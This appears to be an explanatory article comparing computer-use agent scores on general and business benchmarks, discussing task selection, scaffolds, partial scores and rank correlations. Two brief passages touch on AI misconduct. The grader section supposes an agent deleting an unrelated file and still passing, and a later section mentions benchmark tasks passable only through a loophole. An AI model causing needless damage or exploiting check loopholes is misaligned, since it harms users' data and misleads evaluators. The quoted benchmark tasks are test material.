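# Why business-automation benchmarks and general computer-use benchmarks give different scores

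## What the two kinds of benchmark measure

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software, mainly through screenshots, mouse clicks and keystrokes. Researchers and companies compare these agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a check on each result. A general benchmark spreads its tasks over many everyday applications or websites, such as a browser, a mail program and a photo editor. A specialised benchmark stays within one business domain, one platform or one type of office work. Its tasks might involve ordering laptops through a company's IT portal or filling in spreadsheets. Both kinds report a percentage, but what the percentage measures can differ considerably.

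### One task from start to finish

OSWorld, a general benchmark of desktop tasks, includes the instruction "Copy the screenshot 1.png from the desktop to where my cursor is located." Before the agent starts, a script has to put the cursor in place. It restores a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) from a saved snapshot, opens a document in the word processor LibreOffice Writer, and presses the Down key eight times to move the cursor to the ninth line. The keypresses have to wait until Writer has finished loading. According to *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), a post by XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, earlier versions did not guarantee that order, and the setup of several tasks failed before any agent started them.

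The agent then receives the instruction and a screenshot of the whole screen. Some set-ups add the accessibility tree, a text list of the screen's buttons, fields and labels that operating systems provide for assistive tools. The agent responds with an action, such as a click at the point (300, 540) or a key combination. The environment carries out the action and returns a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the agent declares the task done or impossible, or uses up its steps. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave its agents 15 steps. Most 2026 entries in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, had 100.

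When the loop stops, the environment saves open files, copies what it needs out of the virtual machine and passes it to the grader, which is the script, model or person that decides whether the agent completed the task. OSWorld's graders are scripts that check the final state, such as the finished document, a browser cookie or a changed setting, regardless of how the agent got there. Xie and colleagues concede that their graders do little to check for needless damage, so an agent could insert the picture, delete an unrelated file and still pass.

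Formally, Xie and colleagues treat a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, that is, a sequence of choices in a system whose full state the agent never sees. An action *a* in state *s* leads to a new state through a transition function T(s, a), and a reward function R(s, a) gives a value between 0 and 1 at the final step. For N tasks with final rewards r₁ to r_N, the success rate is

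(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N.

If every reward is 0 or 1, the average reward is the share of tasks that the agent completed in full. OSWorld's scripts give partial credit in some cases, so its published success rate can be slightly higher than that share. Thirty of its tasks are impossible because they require features that an application has dropped or never had. The agent earns the point on these tasks by declaring failure.

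### The general benchmarks

A team from the University of Hong Kong, Salesforce Research, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Waterloo released OSWorld in April 2024. They objected that some earlier tests offered only recordings of people at work, with no live computer to act on, and that the interactive ones covered only a few applications or sites. They built 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a free version of Linux. The main programs, most of them open-source, are LibreOffice (documents, spreadsheets and slides), Thunderbird (mail), GIMP (image editing), VLC (media playback), Chrome (web browsing) and VS Code (code editing). Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours writing the tasks from forum questions, tutorials and how-to sites.

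Most OSWorld tasks are small. Steel.dev's *OSWorld*, a page that tracks published scores, quotes requests to turn on Chrome's "Do Not Track" feature and reopen the last closed tab. Of the 369 tasks, 268 need only one application and 101 need several. The median task took human testers 112 seconds in Xie and colleagues' trial. Eight tasks rely on Google Drive and can fail to start because of network problems. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page, the maintainers let testers leave these out, so many reports give results on 361 tasks.

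By 2025, many OSWorld tasks no longer worked as intended. Websites had changed their layout or begun to block automated visitors, some instructions could fairly be read in several ways, and some graders rejected correct work. XLANG Lab collected about 300 such problems, many of them reported by AI companies that were testing agents on OSWorld, and around ten people spent two months on repairs. The lab released the revised test, OSWorld-Verified, on 28 July 2025. To keep scores continuous, it changed the graders rather than the tasks where it could, but it still asks people to compare OSWorld-Verified results only with each other. The lab also began to run agents centrally. Developers who want a place on the verified leaderboard normally submit their agent's code for the lab to run, though institutions it trusts may submit records of their own runs.

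WebArena, the other frequently cited general benchmark, is a year older and uses only a browser. *WebArena* (2023) explains that live websites show CAPTCHAs and change without notice, so testers run their own standalone copies of sites, filled with data from real ones. The sites cover online shopping, forum discussion, software collaboration and content management. One task asks the agent to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, locate them on a map, work out an efficient route and write the route into a file in a code repository. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, and tasks from the same template differ only in names and values.

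### The specialised benchmarks

ServiceNow sells a cloud platform that large companies use for IT support, staff requests and customer service. Its research division led the work on *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024), which presents a test of the ordinary jobs that employees do on that platform. *WorkArena* argues that enterprise software is a promising place to use agents, because the work is repetitive and the interfaces are often awkward, and that earlier benchmarks had left it out. ServiceNow also had an obvious commercial interest in whether agents could do this work.

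WorkArena has 33 tasks, which include sorting and filtering lists, filling in forms, ordering from a catalogue, reading charts and searching a knowledge base. Each task is a template, and WorkArena changes the values to produce 19,912 instances in total. Instances of the same task therefore differ in their details but involve the same kind of work. A script sets up the starting state on a real cloud copy of ServiceNow, the agent gets an instruction and up to 15 steps, and a grader checks the outcome. For a form or an order, the grader queries the platform's database and compares the new record with the expected values. Every task also comes with a script that solves it automatically, which proves that a solution exists.

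WorkArena's instructions contain everything the agent needs, so the benchmark tests the handling of a difficult interface far more than planning or judgement. A single ServiceNow page can contain 40,000 to 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of HTML, with fields that appear, vanish or become compulsory depending on other fields. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 77.8% of catalogue orders but none of the list-filtering tasks, which Drouin and colleagues call fairly simple for a human. *WorkArena++* (2024), a follow-up on the same platform from a few months later, describes the original tasks as "extremely simplistic" and adds 682 tasks at two harder levels that require planning and reasoning.

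Other software companies have built their own benchmarks. Salesforce's SCUBA tests agents on the company's own customer-management software. UiPath, which sells office automation, made UI-CUBE to test agents on business-style interfaces, and also has its own agent on the OSWorld leaderboard.

General and business benchmarks overlap in almost every respect, including who builds them. Salesforce researchers helped to build OSWorld, a general benchmark, and academics in Montreal helped to build WorkArena, a business one. Agents work in a browser in both WorkArena and WebArena, which is a general benchmark. The subject matter also overlaps, since OSWorld has a category of spreadsheet, document and slide tasks, and WebArena includes the kind of content management that people do for a living.

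A specialised suite can also come from a firm that sells neither the software nor the agent. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), published on 8 December by an independent testing company, reports on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, so a specialised test is not necessarily a hard one. (That figure is an average with credit for partly correct files, which makes it a partial score and not a success rate in the strict sense.)

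### Current scores on OSWorld-Verified

A leaderboard entry may describe a bare model or a complete agent product, and the two should be read separately. A model can't click anything without a scaffold, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory and carries out its actions. A bare-model entry uses a minimal scaffold, and the model works from screenshots alone. In what XLANG Lab calls an agentic framework, a developer organises one or more models into a workflow. Often one model plans and another finds the right spot on the screen, and many of these products can also run code. The table lists the leading entries and a few others for comparison. Those marked "official" come from the verified results that Yutori reproduces, last updated on 7 August 2026.

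| System | Type | Score | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | agent product | 90.2% | 25 July 2026 | official |
| Qwen3.8-Max | bare model | 86.1% | August 2026 | Alibaba's figure |
| Claude Fable 5 | bare model | 86.0% | 1 August 2026 | official |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | agent product | 83.6% | 21 May 2026 | official |
| Claude Opus 5 | bare model | 83.4% | 1 August 2026 | official |
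| Pointer Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | agent product | 81.5% | 21 May 2026 | official |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | bare model | 72.1% | 8 March 2026 | official |
| Human testers | – | 72.4% | April 2024 | original OSWorld |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears twice under the same 100-step limit, with scores 9.4 points apart. The difference comes from what Pointer built around the model, including the ability to run code. Scores for the model without Pointer's additions vary too. Steel.dev also lists 78.5%, which Anthropic obtained with its own revised scaffold. The sources agree more closely on Claude Fable 5, which has an official score of 86.0% from one run and an average of 85.0% over five runs by Anthropic.

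The Qwen figure dates from the model's launch, which Alibaba (2026) announced on 3 August. Steel.dev's list runs to 11 October and contains no higher score for a bare model. It also has no entry for OpenAI's GPT-6 series, so these numbers don't include the best models now on sale. OpenAI has published a result for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, which the research organisation Epoch AI describes as a separate, harder benchmark of 108 long tasks.

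Every system in the table except the bare Sonnet 4.6 beats the human figure, and the top systems beat it by a wide margin. In 2024 the best model scored 12.24%. The human figure comes from computer science students who had not used the software before and who did the tasks before the 2025 repairs. An agent that scores 86% has therefore beaten capable beginners, which is a weaker result than beating people who use the program every day.

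### Disagreement in level, ranking and trend

Two benchmarks can disagree in three ways. Drouin and colleagues ran the same agents on WorkArena and WebArena through the same browser software, and their results include a small example of each kind of disagreement. The models are old now, but the comparison is unusually well controlled.

With GPT-4o, the agent completed 42.7% of tasks on WorkArena, the specialised benchmark, and 23.5% on WebArena. Some of the gap may come from tuning, since the team chose each model's settings by testing them on WorkArena and a set of toy web tasks, but not on WebArena. A difference in score level may also mean only that one benchmark is harder. It need not change which of two agents someone chooses, but it matters a great deal to anyone estimating how much of the work will fail.

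A disagreement in ranking matters to buyers because a different agent leads on each benchmark. Drouin and colleagues tested GPT-4o with page text alone and with screenshots added. The text-only version scored higher on WorkArena (42.7% to 41.8%), and the version with screenshots scored higher on WebArena (24.0% to 23.5%). In both cases the standard errors, which express the uncertainty in each score, are larger than the difference between the two versions, so these results are no basis for choosing an agent.

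Scores on the two kinds of benchmark can also rise at different rates from one model to the next. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored similarly low on both tests, with 6.1% on WorkArena and 6.7% on WebArena. GPT-4o scored 36.6 points higher on WorkArena but only 16.8 points higher on WebArena. A company that watched only WebArena would have seen less than half the gain, and might have put off a ServiceNow trial that was already worth running.

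## How far the scores differ for the same agents

The best way to compare two benchmarks is to run the same agent on both and change nothing else. Published scores seldom allow this because the scaffold, step limit or benchmark release usually differs between results. The comparisons below at least keep the model the same, and other differences are noted where they could matter.

### Salesforce tasks and desktop tasks

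In *SCUBA*, Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) took agents that ranked well on OSWorld and tested them on Salesforce, the platform made by the researchers' employer. They interviewed Salesforce users, including administrators, account executives and sales development staff, and turned each workflow from the interviews into a task template. They filled each of the 60 templates with five sets of values to produce 300 tasks. They used ChatGPT to vary the wording of the instructions, and two authors checked the wording by hand. Trained annotators then did the tasks themselves to make sure that a person could finish them.

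The tasks cover three jobs: platform administration, sales and customer service. One task is to schedule a client meeting and move the deal to its next stage. Another is to find out from a call transcript how soon a customer wants an installation. Administrators' tasks can be long. Creating a sales territory with several selection rules takes a person 31 steps on eight pages.

The agents work in a live sandbox, a free developer copy of Salesforce with the same interface customers see. A script queries the platform directly and records whether the agent finished the task and which milestones it reached. Creating a fresh copy of Salesforce for every task would be impractical, so the test software compares the settings before and after each run and reverses the agent's changes.

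Five computer-use agents took the test "zero-shot", which means that they got the instruction and screenshots but no worked example. They had at most 50 steps per task. Agent-S2.5, an open-source scaffold from the company Simular, ran with GPT-5 as its main model and completed 39.0% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 27.0%, and OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent 16.0%. The other two agents were UI-TARS-1.5-7B and OpenCUA-7B, small open models whose developers trained them specifically to operate screens. They completed 2.7% and 0.7%, which is 8 tasks and 2 tasks out of 300. (Agents that could read page data, or that saw a human demonstration first, mostly did better.)

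These results date from October 2025, and newer models have since replaced the systems tested. The results are still useful for understanding the size and pattern of the gap, but not for judging what an agent can do in Salesforce today.

Dai and colleagues plot each agent's drop from its OSWorld score at 50 steps and call the drop significant. The table below pairs four of the five agents with scores from other publications. *OpenCUA* (2025), the paper that introduced that model, reports scores of 28.8%, 27.7% and 27.9% from three runs on OSWorld-Verified at 50 steps. *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of how efficiently agents work, lists UI-TARS-1.5-7B at 26.5% on the original OSWorld with 100 steps. The scores for the two larger systems come from OSWorld-MCP (2025), a variant of OSWorld that adds ready-made software tools. Both systems had only 15 steps, and the entry for Agent-S2.5 does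 not name the model it used. Those two scores can suggest a ranking, but the set-up is too different for a drop in points to mean much.

| Agent | OSWorld score | Conditions | SCUBA | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-S2.5 | 42.1% | OSWorld-MCP, 15 steps | 39.0% | not comparable |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.3% | OSWorld-MCP, 15 steps | 27.0% | not comparable |
| OpenCUA-7B | 28.2% | OSWorld-Verified, 50 steps, mean of three runs | 0.7% | 27.5 points |
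| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 26.5% | original OSWorld, 100 steps | 2.7% | 23.8 points |

OpenCUA-7B completed more than a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld but almost none on the Salesforce benchmark. Its three OSWorld runs scored within about one point of each other, so luck in a single run can't explain the drop. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score fell nearly as far. It lost points because it tended to answer questions in Chinese characters, a problem that had little to do with Salesforce.

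Salesforce's page about the benchmark, *Meet SCUBA*, treats the drop as evidence that moving to a new domain is hard. That is plausible for the two small models. But Claude Sonnet 4 and Agent-S2.5 completed between a quarter and two-fifths of the tasks on the same software, so an unfamiliar domain evidently lowers some agents' scores far more than others'.

### Whether the agents keep their order

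Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two benchmarks put the same agents in the same order. Rank the n agents on each benchmark, take the difference d between each agent's two ranks, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

A value of 1 means both benchmarks put the agents in the same order, and −1 means the orders are exactly reversed. In the table above, Agent-S2.5 comes first and Claude Sonnet 4 second on both tests, while OpenCUA-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B swap third and fourth place. The squared differences in rank are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

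A rank correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence of agreement when there are only four agents. Four of the 24 possible orders give 0.8 or more, so chance alone would produce a value that high one time in six. The swap at the bottom is also uncertain, since it depends on 8 tasks against 2 on SCUBA and on a gap of less than two points between scores from different versions of OSWorld. The scores still show that two systems with large commercial models beat two small open ones on both tests, as most people would have expected.

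### Hospital paperwork

*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, April 2026) tested agents on the administrative work that American hospitals do to get paid. The team, from Stanford University, Stanford Health Care and the company Kinetic Systems, spent more than 100 hours watching hospital staff, who constantly move information between systems. It then built four imitation websites filled with invented patients: a records system that resembles Epic, two insurance portals and a fax service.

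The benchmark has 135 tasks. Sixty concern prior authorisation, where an insurer must approve a treatment in advance, sixty concern claims that an insurer has refused, and the other fifteen are orders for medical equipment. In a hard authorisation task, the agent collects diagnosis codes and other details from the patient's record, submits a request through the insurer's portal, and notes the result in the record. In some equipment orders, the agent should stop because a document is missing or invalid. Two specialists in hospital billing reviewed a sample of 40 tasks, and the team also applied their corrections to related tasks.

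Bedi and colleagues divide the tasks into 1,698 subtasks, an average of nearly 13 per task, and an agent has to pass every subtask to get credit for the task. Scripts check 1,177 of them, and GPT-5.4 judges the other 521, which mostly involve free text such as the reasons for an appeal. The team left out CAPTCHAs, login codes and session timeouts, which makes the test easier than the real job in that respect.

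The researchers ran five models in a common scaffold they had written. They also ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with their makers' own computer-use tools, making seven agents in all. The agents worked from screenshots and had some general advice on using the portals. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's tools, completed 49 of 135 tasks (36.3%), including 11 of the 15 equipment orders but only 15 of the 60 refused claims.

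The next table compares these results with scores on OSWorld. The OSWorld scores for GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen-3.5-27B come from Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a page that collects published results. LLM Stats, a similar site, lists the same score for GPT-5.4. The Claude Opus 4.6 score also comes from LLM Stats, which lists it under OSWorld rather than OSWorld-Verified. The Gemini 3.1 Pro score comes from a CodingFleet review and has the weakest sourcing of the five. The HealthAdminBench totals are calculated from the success rates that Bedi and colleagues report for each type of task.

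| Model | OSWorld or OSWorld-Verified | HealthAdminBench, common scaffold | HealthAdminBench, maker's own tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 11.9% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 5.9% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | 14.8% | 36.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.3% | 15.6% | – |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 56.2% | 13.3% | – |

In the common scaffold, the two models with the highest general scores finish last on the hospital tasks. The rank correlation is −0.6, so the general benchmark predicted the order worse than a random guess would on average. But this number is fragile too. Of the 120 possible orders of five agents, 21 give a correlation of −0.6 or lower, and only five completed tasks separate the top four models in the common scaffold. The correlation also rises to −0.1 if Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are run with their makers' tools. That is probably the fairer comparison, because their OSWorld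 scores most likely come from similar set-ups.

With five agents, chance will produce any correlation weaker than 0.9 more than one time in twenty, so neither −0.6 nor −0.1 is enough to conclude that general benchmarks mislead buyers. The table does show that a lead of a few points on OSWorld is no reason to prefer an agent for this kind of work. GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 2.3 points on OSWorld but trails it by 9.6 points on HealthAdminBench when both use their makers' tools. Even the 9.6-point gap is uncertain, because a success rate from 135 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points.

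The fall in level is much harder to dismiss. Every model in the table lost at least 36 points, whichever scaffold it used.

### Two general benchmarks 63 points apart

The specialised test has been the harder one so far, but OSWorld 2.0 shows why this doesn't mean that business software is what makes agents fail. XLANG Lab built the benchmark with collaborators and described it in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Like its predecessor, it is a general benchmark, and its 108 workflows cover research, creative work, engineering, personal services, finance and administration.

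Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but completes 20.6% of the workflows on OSWorld 2.0, even with 500 steps per workflow, five times the usual limit on the older test. This 63-point gap is wider than the gap between OSWorld and the hospital tasks for either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, each using its maker's own tools.

The work is on a different scale. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours for an OSWorld 2.0 workflow, roughly 48 times as long as for an OSWorld task. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per workflow, against about 30 on the original. (A tool call is one request from the model to act on the computer, for example by clicking or typing.)

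In one workflow, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's reimbursement guide, navigates an old-fashioned portal, and picks the right amounts out of messy receipts. It also has to check those amounts against emails and a bank account, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the claim should contain. The documents also contradict each other at one point, and the agent is supposed to ask the user about this before submitting anything. A second AI model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts. The portals, mailboxes and banks are among 31 websites that XLANG Lab runs itself so that every agent sees the same pages.

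One general benchmark includes filing an expense claim, an ordinary business workflow. A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the benchmark's workflows after studying tutorials and official documentation. Only a few came from interviews with professionals.

Other models' scores fell just as steeply. GPT-5.5 scores 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, according to a table in R&D World (2026), but completed 13.0% of the workflows in OSWorld 2.0. Wizwand lists Kimi K2.6 at 73.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.5% on OSWorld-Verified. On OSWorld 2.0, Kimi K2.6 completed five workflows (4.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed nine (8.3%).

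A larger step limit helped some models and not others. Snorkel AI, which helped with the research and data for *OSWorld 2.0*, publishes a leaderboard for the benchmark with results at 150, 300 and 500 steps. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the workflows at each limit, while Claude Opus 4.7 went from 4.6% at 150 steps to 13.9% at 500.

Workflow length explains part of the difficulty but probably not all of it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. These models complete around 80% of two-minute tasks, so if length were the only obstacle, they would probably score much higher on the shorter workflows.

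A third general benchmark, MyPCBench, gives a score between the other two. It places the agent on a computer set up with one particular person's files and accounts, and its tasks are much shorter than those in OSWorld 2.0. Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* shows Claude Opus 4.8 fully completing 62.0% of the tasks. The same model has published success rates of 83.5%, 62.0% and 20.6% on the three general benchmarks.

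### The newest OSWorld 2.0 results

Much higher scores for OSWorld 2.0 began to appear in August 2026. Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026), first published on 28 August, reports a "73% success rate" for the company's agent Sai, compared with 62.57% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sai would seem to finish more than three times the share of work that Claude Opus 4.8 did two months earlier, when it scored 20.6%.

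A chart caption describes Sai's 73.0% as a partial score, meaning the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent satisfied. Sai completed 28.25% of the workflows in full. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is also a partial score, and Simular puts its full completion at 23.14%. Sai's 73.0% should therefore be compared with Claude Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%. On full completion, Sai led Claude Opus 4.8 by under 8 points, not 52.

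Readers can easily make this mistake when they look up scores themselves. Epoch AI charts the share of workflows that an agent completes in full, while Steel.dev ranks agents on the same benchmark by partial score. The same model may score in the twenties on Epoch AI and in the sixties or seventies on Steel.dev.

The table gives both measures where they exist.

| System | Completed in full | Partial score | Release and tester |
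|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | OSWorld 2.1; Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release with modified tasks and grading; Anthropic |
| Sai | 41.7% | 77.3% | OSWorld 2.1; Simular |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | August release; Meta |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | earlier entry; Snorkel AI |
| Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | OSWorld 2.0; Simular |
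| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | OSWorld 2.0; Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release; XLANG Lab |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | August release, offline tasks only; OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 69.2% | August release, offline tasks only; Google |

Full completion has risen from about 21% in June 2026 to above 40% by the autumn, but part of this fast progress may come from changes to the test. Claude Opus 5 has two results at the same effort setting, 13 points apart. Simular attributes the higher one to OSWorld 2.1, the latest release, so the revision may account for much of the difference. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a family of computer-use agents, leaves scores from a later revision out of its main OSWorld 2.0 table because the task files and the testing software had both changed.

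Some of the rise came without a new model. *StateAct*, a scaffold that works mostly through code, raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 20.6% to 26.9%.

OSWorld-Verified leaves less room to tell strong models apart than the newer OSWorld 2.0. R&D World lists Claude Fable 5 at 85.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified, a gap of 1.6 points. For OSWorld 2.0, Steel.dev lists Anthropic's own figures, which give the same models partial scores of 66.1% and 55.7%, a gap of 10.4 points.

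### A specialised benchmark near its ceiling

The opposite pattern also occurs. Artificial Analysis tried to build a difficult benchmark of office work, but three models scored 98% on its 52 Excel, Word and PowerPoint tasks. Each task gives the agent a short brief and one or more files to edit in a real OneDrive folder, which the agent can reach only through the browser. Most tasks allow at least 120 turns, and one turn can contain several clicks and keystrokes. A script then checks the saved file item by item. For example, if a task were to fill in a missing total, the script would check that the cell shows the right number and that the other cells have not changed.

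Most of the points that the three leaders lost came from two tasks in which the agent has to visually follow a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 100% and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Artificial Analysis tried several ways of making the tasks harder, but none produced fair tasks that separated the best models on browser use. It published its findings instead of a benchmark.

The 98% includes partial credit, so it is comparable to the partial scores in the table above. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the office tasks and 72.6% on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, both at the maximum effort setting. The specialised benchmark was therefore easier for this model, by about 25 points.

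Agents can score much lower in other specialised software than in office software. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) describes 146 tasks in programs that researchers use to draw molecules, analyse tissue images or run physical simulations. The 12 models tested included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The strongest agent averaged about 70% with partial credit, and about 40% on the hardest set. The 70% average is close to the best models' scores on OSWorld 2.0, a general benchmark, and far below their scores in Excel.

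## Checking which tasks were chosen and who chose them

A benchmark score is an average over the tasks its makers chose. In HealthAdminBench, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's tools completed 73% of the equipment orders but only 25% of the denied claims. With more equipment orders and fewer claims, the same agent would have scored higher on the same imitation websites. Task selection is the easiest cause of a gap to check, because most makers publish or at least describe their tasks and the check doesn't require running an agent.

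### Forum questions and tutorials

OSWorld draws on forum questions and tutorials, which reflect what people want to do with a computer but favour small problems. Someone who gets stuck on one step posts about that step and leaves out the larger task it belongs to. *OSWORLD 2.0* adds that companies rarely publish complete workflows, because these often involve sensitive data and in-house tools.

Epoch AI reviewed the 361 OSWorld tasks that testers normally use. One of its two reviewers sorted every task, and the other checked a random sample. The review takes its action counts from OSWorld-Human, where an action is a click, a text entry or a keyboard command. The median task needs six actions. About 12% of tasks need more than 20, and 5% need more than 50. In a typical six-action task, a picture is already open in the image editor GIMP and the agent has to fill the background with green.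 One long task, which needs 104 actions, is to mark students' multiple-choice English papers and enter the results in a spreadsheet.

The median task can be done in as few as six actions, while the figure of about 30 steps per task given earlier is the average number one agent took. That average is higher because it includes steps the agent spent looking around and correcting itself, and because the few long tasks pull it up.

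A large part of OSWorld also needs little clicking. Epoch AI found that an agent can complete about 15% of the tasks with typed commands alone, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. A high score may therefore depend a lot on coding skill, which is of limited use to a company that plans to give its agent only a browser.

Many OSWorld instructions are also ambiguous. One begins "Align the first textbox on slide 3 to the right", which could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it. On two of the slides the boxes belong to groups, so it is also unclear which box comes first. One reviewer thought the task hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended answer, which was to align the text in the top box. The review estimates that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, because human testers completed 72% of them. That limit is doubtful, since a person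 can guess right on an ambiguous task. An agent that is good with software but bad at guessing what people mean would lose points on OSWorld but not on WorkArena, where the instructions are complete.

### Interviews and surveys of workers

The interviews behind SCUBA brought in work that nobody would write a forum post about, but the benchmark still has no tasks that depend on paid features. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, interviews produced good tasks but were too expensive to use widely, while questionnaires produced few usable ones because people misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely answered follow-up questions.

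The question researchers ask workers also matters. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) started from a survey of more than 1,500 workers, who rated which of their duties they would like AI to take over. Its 130 tasks cover 35 occupations, and agents do them by working through files rather than clicking through applications. The paper compares JobBench with GDPval, a test of professional work whose makers chose tasks for their economic value. For reporters, GDPval includes editing an article using sources that somebody has already collected. JobBench includes checking several years of water-quality data against government guidance, because reporters most wanted to hand over checking facts in reference material.

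GDPval and JobBench could both fairly be called tests of a reporter's work. Leading models score above 70 on GDPval, but the best of 36 model and scaffold combinations reached 45.9 on JobBench's main set. Task choice probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because JobBench awards a group of points only if the agent meets every condition for that group, which lowers scores on any set of tasks.

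### Tasks that current models fail

Some benchmark makers write a large pool of tasks, run leading models on them and keep the ones the models often fail. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes such a filter for a collection of agent tasks drawn from many benchmarks. Three models each tried every candidate task three times in each of two scaffolds, and a task passed the filter if no more than 6 of the 18 attempts succeeded. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) began with 599 candidate tasks, on which the best models scored consistently high. Its makers kept only the ten hardest groups of tasks. They had already removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask for more information, although deciding when to ask is part of office work.

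A low score on a benchmark like this is partly a result of the filter, and it doesn't show how often such hard tasks come up at work. *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over workplace documents, discarded every task that all three models on its panel could solve, then tested two models from outside the panel on a sample of 102 discarded tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 solved 92% and 95% of these, compared with about 59% and 50% of the tasks that *AGORA* kept. If the discarded tasks had made up half of the original pool, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have scored about 76% on the whole pool, 17 points more than on the published benchmark.

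Since the discarded tasks were also easy for models outside the panel, AGORA's filter probably lowered every model's score without penalizing the panel's models much more than others. Other filters can be less fair to the panel's models, because some tasks pass only when those models happen to fail. If agents solve a task half the time and their attempts are independent, the task has a 12% chance of passing Harbor-Index's filter. The same models will tend to do better when they try it again, which can be mistaken for progress.

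Selecting tasks that agents fail can also select broken tasks. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 command-line tasks that every agent had failed. Only 78 proved to be genuine unsolved problems. Another 14 had a faulty reference solution or check, 8 ran into limits of the test infrastructure, 4 could be passed only by exploiting a loophole, and 21 had never been shown to be solvable. More than a third of these seemingly very hard tasks may therefore have been flawed. Li and colleagues guarded against this by keeping a task only if several agents' attempts, taken together, met more than 90% of its requirements.

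### A list of controls and known failures

*UI-CUBE*, by Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues at UiPath (2025), starts from two weaknesses of existing agents. They cope badly with unfamiliar versions of a control, and they lose track of work with many steps. For each type of control, the team listed the ways designers vary it and built as many as 20 versions. The 20 date pickers, for example, differ in whether the user chooses one day or a range, whether the calendar pops up or sits in the page, and how they handle time zones. The benchmark's 136 simple tasks use controls like these.

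The 90 complex tasks test coordination. Fifty involve copying data or following a business process, such as compiling quarterly sales or merging duplicate customer records. The other forty take place in imitations of Salesforce, SAP, Workday, the expense system Concur and a project board.

This approach is good at showing where an agent fails, but less suited to predicting how much of a company's work the agent would finish. Six of the seven groups of simple tasks contain exactly 20 tasks each, so choosing a time of day counts for as much as working with lists and tables, which most office staff surely do far more often. The paper describes its mix of actions as reflecting real automation work, but the equal group sizes are a design decision and don't measure how often workers do each kind of task.

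The table shows averages over three screen sizes. "UiPath agent" is UiPath's own scaffold, which UiPath tested with three different models as the planner, the part that decides what to do next.

| Agent | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| UiPath agent with GPT-5 | 84.8% | 19.4% |
| UiPath agent with GPT-5 mini | 77.0% | 18.4% |
| OpenAI's computer-use preview | 70.3% | 10.5% |
| UiPath agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 11.9% |
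| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 66.7% | 9.5% |

All of these models are now old, so the absolute scores matter less than the drop from one column to the other. Other business benchmarks from the same period have a similar drop. Cristescu and colleagues cite WorkArena++, where GPT-4o scored 42.7% on single-action tasks and 3% on tasks that combined several actions, all on the ServiceNow platform. They also cite OfficeBench, where success fell from 64.5% with one application to 21.4% with three.

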